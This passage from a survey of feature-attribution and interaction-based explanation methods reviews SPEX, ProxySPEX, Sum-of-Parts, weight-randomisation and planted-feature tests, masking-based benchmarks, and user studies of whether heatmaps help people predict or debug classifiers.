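| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – | −0.31 |

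SPEX beats LIME in every row, so the interactions are real and large enough to matter. On the shorter inputs, counting only pairs of features achieves most of the same gain over LIME, and on the shorter HotpotQA inputs it does slightly better than SPEX. On the question tasks, SPEX leaves roughly 40 percent of the variation unexplained.

A negative $R^2$ means that a method predicts worse than always guessing the average output. SHAP scores very poorly on this test, which does not suit it. The test masks hide about half the features, as do most of the masks that SPEX and LIME use, whereas Kernel SHAP gives such masks little weight.

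In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative because it leaves "fails" on its own. Single-word methods give both words positive weight, even though "fails" alone is negative, whereas SPEX identifies the double negative as a joint effect. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, people had marked three as necessary for the answer, and SPEX's strongest three-way term was for exactly those three. This makes the explanation plausible, but the sentences a reader needs may not be the ones the model used.

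SPEX can also help find the cause of an error. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley puzzle so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP gave the most negative weights to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences had a negative joint effect with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

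That explanation is only a guess, but Kang and colleagues tested a similar one for Llama 3.2 3B, a model that answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched yet and so should, if anything, make the correct answer more likely. Removing the sentence raised the model's accuracy to 20.8 percent. This is good evidence that the sentence was misleading the model, though occluding whole sentences could have revealed this with far fewer runs.

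### ProxySPEX, a cheaper version based on trees

Running a large language model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of computation. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by using a pattern they found in SPEX's results. When a group of features has one of the largest Fourier terms, the groups made by leaving out one of its features usually do too. In samples from a review task and an image-captioning task, this was true of more than 80 percent of these smaller groups.

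Part of this pattern comes from the Fourier form itself. In a score of $4AB$, neither A nor B has an effect of its own, but the Fourier terms are 1 for the empty set, −1 for A, −1 for B and 1 for the pair, so the terms for the single patches are as large as the pair's. The pattern helps to find large terms, but it does not show that each word in a group has an effect of its own.

ProxySPEX first runs the model on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. A tree splits on one feature and then on another, so it easily learns combinations that build on smaller ones.

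The next step converts each tree into Fourier terms exactly, working up from its leaves. At a split on some feature, the program takes the terms of the "absent" and "present" branches. Their average gives the terms without that feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it. Suppose a tree for the two-patch score splits on A and then on B:

- With A absent, the outputs are 0 and 1, which gives a constant of 0.5 and a B term of −0.5.
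- With A present, the outputs are 2 and 7, which gives a constant of 4.5 and a B term of −2.5.
- Combining the branches gives a constant of 2.5, an A term of −2, a B term of −1.5 and a pair term of 1, as in the earlier table.

ProxySPEX adds up the terms from all the trees and keeps the largest ones. About 200 terms are enough to match the fidelity of the full set on the two tasks tested. ProxySPEX can then re-estimate these terms by regression on the same outputs if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

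Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. Their inputs were reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25 percent better on average than a linear model fitted to the same runs. The linear model stopped improving as the number of masks grew, as expected if its remaining error came from interactions. At equal fidelity, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX overall on the reviews and five times as fast on the photographs.

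Boosted trees do badly when features interact in large groups but not in smaller ones. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten random groups of five features, with no terms for any smaller groups, and the trees had trouble fitting it. They also warn that if the trees do not match the model well, the interactions found may not represent the model's reasoning.

### Outputs under masking and the computation behind them

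Even a perfect expansion describes only the model's outputs. If two networks give the same output for every mask, they have the same terms, even if they compute those outputs differently. Butler and colleagues likewise say that ProxySPEX finds which combinations of inputs matter, but that finding out how the model computes with them requires studying its internals.

The terms can even suggest a calculation that the network does not perform. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if at least one of two patches shows a dog. Its AND terms are 1 for each patch and −1 for the pair, as if the network counted the dog twice and then subtracted the extra count. With ten such patches, the rule "any of these ten" is still simple, but its expansion has 1,023 terms, each either 1 or −1. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, SPEX found negative terms of this kind for different parts of the dog, which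 indicates that the parts were partly redundant, and a positive term for the dog and the ball together.

Whether a model counts as sparse also depends on the kind of terms used to describe it. A detector that responds only when ten features are all present can be written as one AND term, but it has 1,024 Fourier terms of equal size. The best 200 of these would explain only about a fifth of the variation in its outputs. High fidelity with 200 terms therefore shows that one kind of term can describe the model's outputs simply, on inputs with about half their words missing, but not that the model contains 200 corresponding parts.

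A list of terms is also harder to read than a list of words. SPEX kept 82 terms on average for reviews of more than 1,000 words, but 370 for reviews of 8 to 15 words. Fourier terms are particularly hard to interpret because they depend on whether an even or odd number of words is present, and few people think that way. Converting them to AND terms makes each one clearer but can make the list much longer, since one Fourier term for five features becomes 32 AND terms. Both groups of researchers acknowledge the problem and call for better ways to display interactions.

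### An error bound for single-feature attributions

*Sum-of-Parts* instead presents a network that makes its predictions from groups of features. The paper motivates this design by proving the lower bound mentioned earlier on the error of single-feature attributions for two kinds of simple function.

One theorem concerns the detector that needs all $d$ of its features. When all are present, removing any group of them lowers the output by 1. Attributions $\alpha_i$ predict that removing a group $S$ lowers it by the sum of the group's attributions, so the total error over all non-empty groups is

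$$\sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \Big|\,1 - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\,\Big|$$

The theorem gives a lower bound on this total for any choice of attributions. From calculations for up to 20 features, the researchers conjectured that the bound keeps growing exponentially. For this function, the exact minimum when $d$ is even is $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$, which is 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty.

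The total minimum error grows with the number of features $d$, but more slowly than the number of groups, $2^d$. The minimum error averaged over all groups therefore falls from 0.25 for two features to 0.18 for twenty.

A second theorem concerns adding features to an empty input, for a function that is the sum of two overlapping detectors. With 18 features, each detector needs 12, and they share six. If every attribution were zero, the total error would be 128 over 262,144 groups, or about 0.0005 per group, because the output is zero for nearly all of them. Yet the explanation would be useless, since it would imply that no feature matters when all are present and the output is 2. The theorems establish that single-feature attributions cannot be exact for these functions, but the total error is a poor guide to how misleading they are. (The paper describes the features as correlated, but the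 proofs only require them to act together.)

Groups avoid the error completely. For the first detector, one group of all the features, with weight 1, predicts the effect of every removal if the group loses its whole contribution when any member is missing. More generally, the paper proves that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups, one per term, as in the AND expansion. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but not that a real image classifier needs only a few or that training will find them.

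### A network that predicts from groups

The network in *Sum-of-Parts* computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i(x)\, h(g_i \odot x)$$

Here $h$ is a fixed, existing classifier, and $g_i \odot x$ is the input with everything outside group $i$ masked. For each input, a trained attention module generates up to 20 groups, each containing 20 percent of the patches or words. The classifier scores each group separately. A second module gives the groups weights $c_i$, many of them zero, and the network adds up the weighted scores. Training uses only the correct labels, so nobody has to specify the groups.

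The table compares this network with the original classifiers, which are a vision transformer for photographs from ImageNet-S and the language model BERT for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. The SHAP, LIME and RISE rows give results for the same classifiers when they receive only the 20 percent of features that each method ranked highest. RISE scores features by averaging the model's outputs over random masks.

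| Model | Error on ImageNet-S | Error on MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, whole input | 9.7% | 31.8% |
| Network with learned groups | 26.7% | 36.6% |
| Top 20% by SHAP | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Top 20% by LIME | 32.7% | 47.5% |
| Top 20% by RISE | 73.2% | 36.6% |
| BagNet | 50.1% | – |

On photographs, the learned groups gave the lowest error of any explainable model tested, but their error was still nearly three times the original classifier's. The lead over SHAP is small, with stated margins of 1.7 and 2.7 points, and RISE did equally well on the text. BagNet's result is hard to interpret because the updated BagNet-33 has an error of only 34.5 percent on the usual ImageNet test. Using five groups was nearly as accurate as using 20, but using only two raised the error by six points.

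The network scores perfectly on the paper's fidelity test, but this test checks only that the contributions add up to the output, which they do by design. A more demanding test gradually enlarges or shrinks the groups and measures how quickly the predicted probability changes. On ImageNet, the network had the best scores of 15 methods, 0.930 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.109 for deletion (lower is better). On MultiRC, it had the best insertion score but the worst deletion score of 12 methods. The researchers suggest that its groups compensate for one another when features disappear, and that this does not make the explanation less faithful. That seems reasonable, but each method is paired with its own way of making predictions, so good scores may also reflect the model rather than the explanation.

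Another concern is that the choice of groups could reveal the class. If the attention module drew a differently shaped group for each class, the classifier could rely on the shape and mostly ignore the contents. The researchers tested this by training other models to predict the class from the outlines of the groups alone. A convolutional network got 0.10 percent right, which is chance for 1,000 classes, and they concluded that the groups do not leak the label. However, a simple linear model got 2.62 percent right, about 26 times chance, so there is some leak, though it seems small.

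The sum is also less informative than BagNet's. Each group covers about ten times as much of the photograph as a BagNet-33 patch, and the sum does not explain how the fixed classifier combines the patches within a group. The modules that choose and weight the groups also use the rest of the photograph, so a change outside a group can alter which patches the group contains and how much weight it gets.

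The explanation applies only to the new network. On ImageNet-S, the original classifier is right about 90 percent of the time and the new network about 73 percent, so for at least 17 photographs in every 100 the original is right and the new network is wrong. Even when the two agree, the new network's groups show how the original classifier responds to photographs with 80 percent of their patches blacked out. The original may use other evidence when it is given the whole photograph.

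## Tests of explanation methods against known answers

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays, many of which come from a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. The network may use signs of a tumour, or it may use only the timestamp. If it uses only the timestamp but a heatmap highlights the tumour, the heatmap is wrong, yet it looks the same as a correct heatmap of a network that does use the tumour. A developer who suspected the timestamp could erase it and run the network again. But people mostly want attribution methods to find cues they did not suspect, and for those they have nothing to check the heatmap against.

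*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people cannot confidently tell whether a surprising heatmap comes from a faulty explanation or a flawed model. Bilodeau and colleagues changed one feature at a time and reran the network, which answers narrow questions about the model's behaviour but does not produce a complete correct explanation. Researchers have therefore built tests for which they know at least part of the correct answer.

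### Randomising the network's weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers should therefore change an explanation of what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this with an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet. They randomised the weights one block at a time, in 17 steps from the output down to the first layer. After each step they compared new heatmaps with the originals.

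The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but the Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same, even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which gives clean, detailed pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, failed in the same way. Such maps cannot help anyone debug a trained network, because they look almost the same for an untrained one.

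Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of pixels by signed attribution lost its correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the ranking by absolute value stayed similar, and a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks had been randomized. This is because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. For a handwritten digit on a black background, with black as the baseline, every background pixel gets exactly zero whatever the gradients are. The map therefore has the shape of the digit even if the network has learned nothing.

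Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network, and found them strikingly similar. They explained the similarity for a network with a single 3×3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter's outputs around that pixel are above zero. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map whether or not the network uses them.

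In a second test, networks were trained on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels. Such a network cannot have learned what a zero looks like. Yet for an image of a zero, Guided Backprop still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and someone judging the map by eye could easily have accepted it.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that a method explains a network well, because a method that used the network's weights only to generate random noise would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods. LIME would probably pass, since masking changes a random network's output differently from a trained network's, but the weights LIME assigns to features can still describe a network badly, as the five-part detector showed.

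Failing the tests is stronger evidence, though not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that weight randomisation results depend on the images. The study used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and two networks, one trained to name the digit and the other to name the shape. A map that merely traced edges would highlight both objects for both networks. Guided Backprop's maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random network, so the method passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient. Guided Backprop's maps can evidently depend on what a network has learned, at least in simple tasks. In a photograph with one object, the object's edges may dominate the map for any network.

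### Planting a feature the model must use

A more demanding test forces the network to use a particular feature and checks whether the explanation identifies it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and trained models so that some features mattered more to one model than to another, then compared the attributions. Zhou and colleagues object that a model doesn't necessarily use every predictive feature. If the background and an added object both predict the label perfectly, a network can rely on either, and the experimenter doesn't know which.

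To avoid this problem, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of pairs of similar bird species and gave each photograph a random label, so that nothing about the bird predicted the label. They then altered every photograph labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. A network that ignores the alteration will be right about half the time, so one that is right more than 95 percent of the time must be using the altered region almost exclusively.

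For each heatmap, they computed the share of the attribution inside that region $F$:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. A correct map should score close to 1, while a random map would score about the region's share of the image. The region has to be the same for altered and unaltered photographs, because a network can legitimately base a negative answer on the absence of a watermark.

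Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 passed the accuracy threshold. None of the five methods tested on these networks (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed nearly all of its attribution inside the regions that carried information about the label. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent inside regions that covered an average of 40 percent of the image. That is clearly better than chance, but nearly a third of its attribution went to uninformative pixels.

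This score penalises noisy maps somewhat too heavily. It adds up absolute values, so faint noise elsewhere in the image lowers it even if the brightest pixels are all in the right place and a person looking at the map might still notice the watermark. Other results are more clearly failures of the methods. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied more on the alteration, but only SHAP's attributions for watermarks rose consistently with accuracy. SHAP was also better at finding large watermarks than small ones, although people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for instance, can mask a watermark but cannot add one where it is missing.

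Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network classified over 97 percent of the reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. Its attention weights control how much each word's representation counts towards the final answer. People often read such weights as explanations. The articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention.

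The attention weights may correctly show which representations the classifier used without showing which words it depended on. An earlier layer of this network combines each word with its neighbours, so information about an article may have spread to the words around it. The weights also varied between training runs. When only the articles in the first half of a review were informative, those articles got 15.9 percent of the attention on average over 11 runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7.

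Models that first select a few words and then classify using only those did much better, and their selections were almost perfect in the simpler version of the test. When half of the articles were uninformative, however, these models selected some of those and missed some informative ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train one that is sure to use a known feature and check that their method finds it.

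### Masking the top-ranked features

Planting a feature requires training a special network. For an existing network, the usual test is to mask the features with the highest attributions and measure how far the output falls, as Brendel and Bethge did with BagNet's heatmaps. This test can mislead even for a simple model. If either of two patches is enough for the answer "dog", masking the first changes nothing, so that patch wrongly appears irrelevant. Masked images are also unlike anything in the training data, which may lower the output even if the masked pixels didn't matter.

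Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They masked the top-ranked pixels in every image and trained a new network on the result. Because the new network was trained on masked images, if it does badly, the masked pixels presumably contained the information. By this measure, many popular methods did no better than random rankings. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result on three small datasets. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random when 90 percent of the pixels were masked.

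Cai and colleagues argue that ROAR is at fault. A new network can learn from any information left in the images, including information that the original network never used. Carter and colleagues' networks, for instance, could learn a lot from a few randomly chosen pixels. A perfectly faithful explanation could therefore fail ROAR's test.

Negative attributions make this worse. ROAR masks the pixels with the highest attributions first, so the most negative ones remain, and these often lie on the object. Suppose a network gives the classes "kite" and "balloon" equal logits until a patch of coloured fabric adds 1 to the kite logit and 2 to the balloon logit. The patch is evidence for a kite, but it lowers the probability of "kite" from 0.50 to 0.27, so its attribution for that probability is negative. ROAR would leave the patch in the image, and the new network could use it to recognise kites.

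Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. In the version that takes the least computation, about a hundredth as much, they retrain only the network's last layer. They also run the reverse test, masking the pixels with the largest absolute attributions first. They then measure the area between the two tests' accuracy curves as the masked share grows. The area should be about zero for a random ranking and large for a good one. The table gives some of their results on ImageNet for ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a vision transformer.

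| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Integrated Gradients did well on ResNet-50 but only slightly better than a random ranking on Swin-T. Cai and colleagues suggest that interactions between features may cancel out along the method's straight path. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the gradient is zero everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both features get zero attribution, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the calculation off the line, which may be why it helps so much.

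The new test also has weaknesses. Part of the case for it is that it ranked Integrated Gradients first on the small datasets, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory, but the purpose of such a test is to check whether that theory holds for real networks. They also masked pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour that method. Finally, a method could score well partly because its choice of which pixels to keep reveals the class, as probably happened in Carter and colleagues' experiments.

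### The value that replaces the masked features

Masking tests also depend on the replacement value, as LIME and SHAP do. In *AIM* (2026), Hsieh, Fang and Wei compared three replacements on images, sound recordings and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. They replaced masked features with zeros, with estimates from neighbouring values, or with values from a copy of the input that had small changes designed to increase the network's error. The third method, which they call AIM, keeps the result close to the original input, whereas zeros can leave black patches in a photograph or silence in a recording.

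The three replacements led to different conclusions about which explanation method was the most faithful. Hsieh and colleagues compared methods in six settings, including photographs, sound waveforms and the timing of EEG signals. The same method came first with zeros and with neighbouring values in four of the six settings. The method that came first with AIM was different from both in every setting. For photographs, for example, Grad-CAM came first with zeros and neighbouring values, while a smoothed variant of it came first with AIM.

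Hsieh and colleagues used random rankings to find out which replacement to trust. Masking the top or the bottom of a random ranking first should make no difference on average, so any gap comes from the test itself. The gap was generally smallest with AIM. In 30 of 48 configurations, AIM also ranked the methods more consistently, whether the most or the least important features were masked first. They acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee an unbiased test. AIM computes its replacement values from the network's gradients, so it may favour explanations that also use gradients. Its small gap on random rankings doesn't rule this out, because those rankings use no gradients.

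### Language models and human rationales

The choice of replacement matters at least as much for text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations of seven fairly small language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. They kept the 20 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

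$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. They then did the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so an uninformative explanation should have a win rate of about 50 percent.

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input a score of 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive", the two words with the most attention, gives 0.72, which retains 79 percent of the difference between those scores. That is more than 46 of 50 random sets of words retained. The words selected by gradient, "a" and "movie", retained less than every random set.

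Basu and Chakraborty removed the other tokens in two ways, by deleting them and by replacing them with text from other examples. The table shows some of the win rates. IMDB consists of long film reviews, and in e-SNLI the model decides how two sentences are logically related.

| Model and task | Explanation | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
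| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention looks slightly better than the gradient when tokens are deleted, but worse than random and far worse than the gradient when they are replaced. Neither way of removing tokens is clearly right. Deletion leaves a fragment that no one would write, while the replacement text may contain evidence for another answer, which the kept words have to outweigh. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both and trusting a result only if the two tests agree, as they do for Qwen.

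Basu and Chakraborty also report that explanations were "anti-faithful", with win rates below 50 percent, in 18 of 56 configurations with deletion. Fourteen of these used the gradient. Most of the 18 were fairly close to chance, and only two were below 40 percent, the threshold for "anti-faithful" in their own chart. A fairer description is that the gradient often did no better than random words and occasionally did much worse.

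In the e-SNLI dataset, people have marked the words that justify each answer. Basu and Chakraborty used these marks to check whether faithful explanations are also the ones that people find sensible. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the marked words was between −0.04 and 0.04. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that human judgement cannot test faithfulness. However, the result comes from only one dataset, and the win rate for a single example depends on the method of removing words and is noisy, which could hide a modest correlation.

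### Different networks, different heatmaps

Re Depaolini and Hasson examined how much the explanations of different networks agree. They trained a small network on top of each of six image networks with fixed weights to predict how authentic people had rated AI-generated images. They trained ten versions for each image network and explained the predictions with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks squares of three sizes.

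Within a network, the maps of the ten versions agreed well, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Between networks, agreement was low to moderate for Grad-CAM and low for LIME. For square masking it was close to zero, except between VGG16 and VGG19, whose maps had a correlation of 0.35.

The disagreement could mean that the explanations fail or that the networks really use different parts of the image. The table has some evidence on both. The second column shows how well the predictions matched people's authenticity ratings. The third shows the same correlation after controlling for people's separate ratings of image quality. The last shows how well LIME's linear model fitted the network's outputs on masked images.

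| Network | Correlation with ratings | After removing quality | LIME's fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The two VGG networks predicted authenticity almost entirely through image quality, while the others also used something beyond it, so one would expect their maps to differ. Averaging the predictions of all 60 versions raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, which suggests that the networks also made partly different errors.

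But LIME's linear model also fit poorly, leaving 40 to 56 percent of the variation unexplained on average, with an $R^2$ as low as 0.21 for single images, so Re Depaolini and Hasson treat its maps with caution. The good agreement among the ten versions of each network is less reassuring than it looks, because they shared the same fixed image features and differed only in the small network on top. When Caraker and colleagues retrained whole networks on tabular data, the ranking of features often changed.

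Both causes probably contribute. This experiment cannot separate them, but one with a planted feature could. If several networks all had to use the same watermark and their maps still disagreed about it, the disagreement would come from the explanations.

### One network, conflicting explanations

When two methods disagree about the same network, the disagreement must come from the methods. Krishna and colleagues documented such conflicts in 2022. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a neural network predicts that a patient has diabetes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give a large positive weight to the patient's glucose level. But SHAP gives body mass index a negative weight, as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients gives it a positive one.

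At least one of the two would mislead a doctor who took the sign as the direction of the effect. But they may both be calculated correctly, because the sign of an attribution can flip when the baseline changes, as it did for the credit applicant's income, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients often use different baselines. Re Depaolini and Hasson also found a conflict between methods. For the average of their 60 predictors, LIME's linear model fitted reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of 0.6 to 0.7, but its maps correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6 with those from square masking.

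Rawal and colleagues doubt that masking tests can settle such conflicts. LIME, SHAP and the tests all measure how the output reacts to artificial changes in the input. A test may therefore favour the method whose changes are most like its own, as Pihlgren and Främling's heavy masking may have done. Rawal and colleagues instead score an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output on real data. This avoids artificial inputs, but a feature can predict a model's output without the model using it, as race could in the example about reoffending.

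### Hundreds of metrics and no agreed standard

Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 for ways to score explanations automatically. They found 362 publications that each proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen groups are meant to measure faithfulness directly. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and researchers disagree about when to use each one.

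The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with known or annotated answers. Some of these tests use planted features, and others use images in which people have marked the part that ought to matter. The marked images favour plausible explanations. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, its heatmap should highlight the snow, but such a test would count that heatmap as wrong. The next largest group, with 75 publications, masks features in the order of their attributions. Ten publications use retraining tests and five use weight randomisation.

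Many metrics measure something other than faithfulness. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, measured how much heatmaps change when a photograph is slightly different but the predicted class stays the same. They warn that a method can be perfectly stable and still highlight irrelevant features. Grad-CAM was the most stable of four methods, which may be partly because its maps are coarse. They also compare maps pixel by pixel, even after rotating the photograph by 15 degrees or shifting it by 20 pixels, so a correct heatmap loses points for moving with the object.

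Since there are no agreed thresholds, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several metrics and comparing each explanation with a random one. That comparison takes little computation, and it was enough to reveal the flaw in the explanation that picked "a" and "movie" as the words that made a film review positive.

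## Whether local explanations help people judge a model

Automatic tests compare an explanation with the network, but most explanations are meant for people. An explanation could change how much people trust a model, how often their own answers are right, and whether they notice the model's faults. It may have one of these effects without the others. For instance, a heatmap that makes doctors trust a good model more may also make them trust a bad one more.

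### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations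 and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The number of students who mentioned snow rose sharply, from 12 to 25, and the explanations probably caused most of the increase. But nearly half the students had already guessed at snow from the predictions alone, and the experiment had no comparison group that took a second look at the photographs without explanations. It also didn't include a good classifier, so the fall in trust can't show that explanations help people tell a good model from a bad one. They might just make people more suspicious of any model. The fault was also easy to find, because snow fills much of the picture and is easy to name.

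Another of their experiments did include a better model. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was right for 94.0 percent of test posts but only 57.3 percent of web pages on the same subjects, because it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. The other, trained on cleaned posts, was right for 88.6 percent of the test posts and 69.0 percent of the web pages. People without machine-learning expertise compared explanations of six posts from each classifier, and most picked the one that did better on the web pages. Other participants marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and retraining it without those words improved it.

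Text may be an easy case for this kind of explanation. Someone who sees "Posting" at the top of the list knows exactly what the classifier used, whereas a highlighted region of a photograph often doesn't show what in that region the classifier used.

### Predicting what a model will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used huskies and wolves again, with a stronger design. It tested whether heatmaps helped 1,150 people, recruited online, to predict a model's answers. Each participant saw five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without a heatmap, and did this three times. Half of the model's answers about huskies and wolves were wrong, so being able to tell the animals apart did not help participants predict them.

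Some participants saw heatmaps during training and others saw only the answers. A third group saw maps of the parts of a picture that generally draw people's attention, computed without the model, to check whether any heatmap would help by making people look more carefully. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for huskies and wolves, for two families of leaves that laypeople cannot tell apart, and for two species of fox that a ResNet-50 often confuses.

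| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Heatmaps clearly helped with the huskies and wolves, so a second look alone does not explain the original result. They helped a little with the leaves and not at all with the foxes. The best method also varied by task. Grad-CAM did best on the huskies and wolves, but on the leaves it was not significantly better than showing no heatmap over all three rounds.

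Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail when people need to know what about a region matters, not only where it is. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, for example, it doesn't show whether the model treats pointed ears or broad ones as evidence. To test this, they measured how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes in each pair looked, and found that the heatmaps helped less when the regions were more alike. Their explanation seems plausible, but it rests on only three pairs of classes. The model's rule for foxes may also have been too complicated for anyone to learn from 15 photographs.

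They also scored each method with a deletion test, but the scores did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. They call this alarming for the field, and it would be if deletion scores measured faithfulness well. But the scores depend heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, so the result may be stronger evidence against the test than against the usefulness of faithful explanations.

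### Cues that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal cues that the user hasn't been told about. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. They made some networks faulty by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes switched its answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if none of the cues did so more than 10 percent of the time.

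They compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. On their scale of visual similarity, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything over 0.75 is high. The table gives the scores for hand X-rays with the tag.

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
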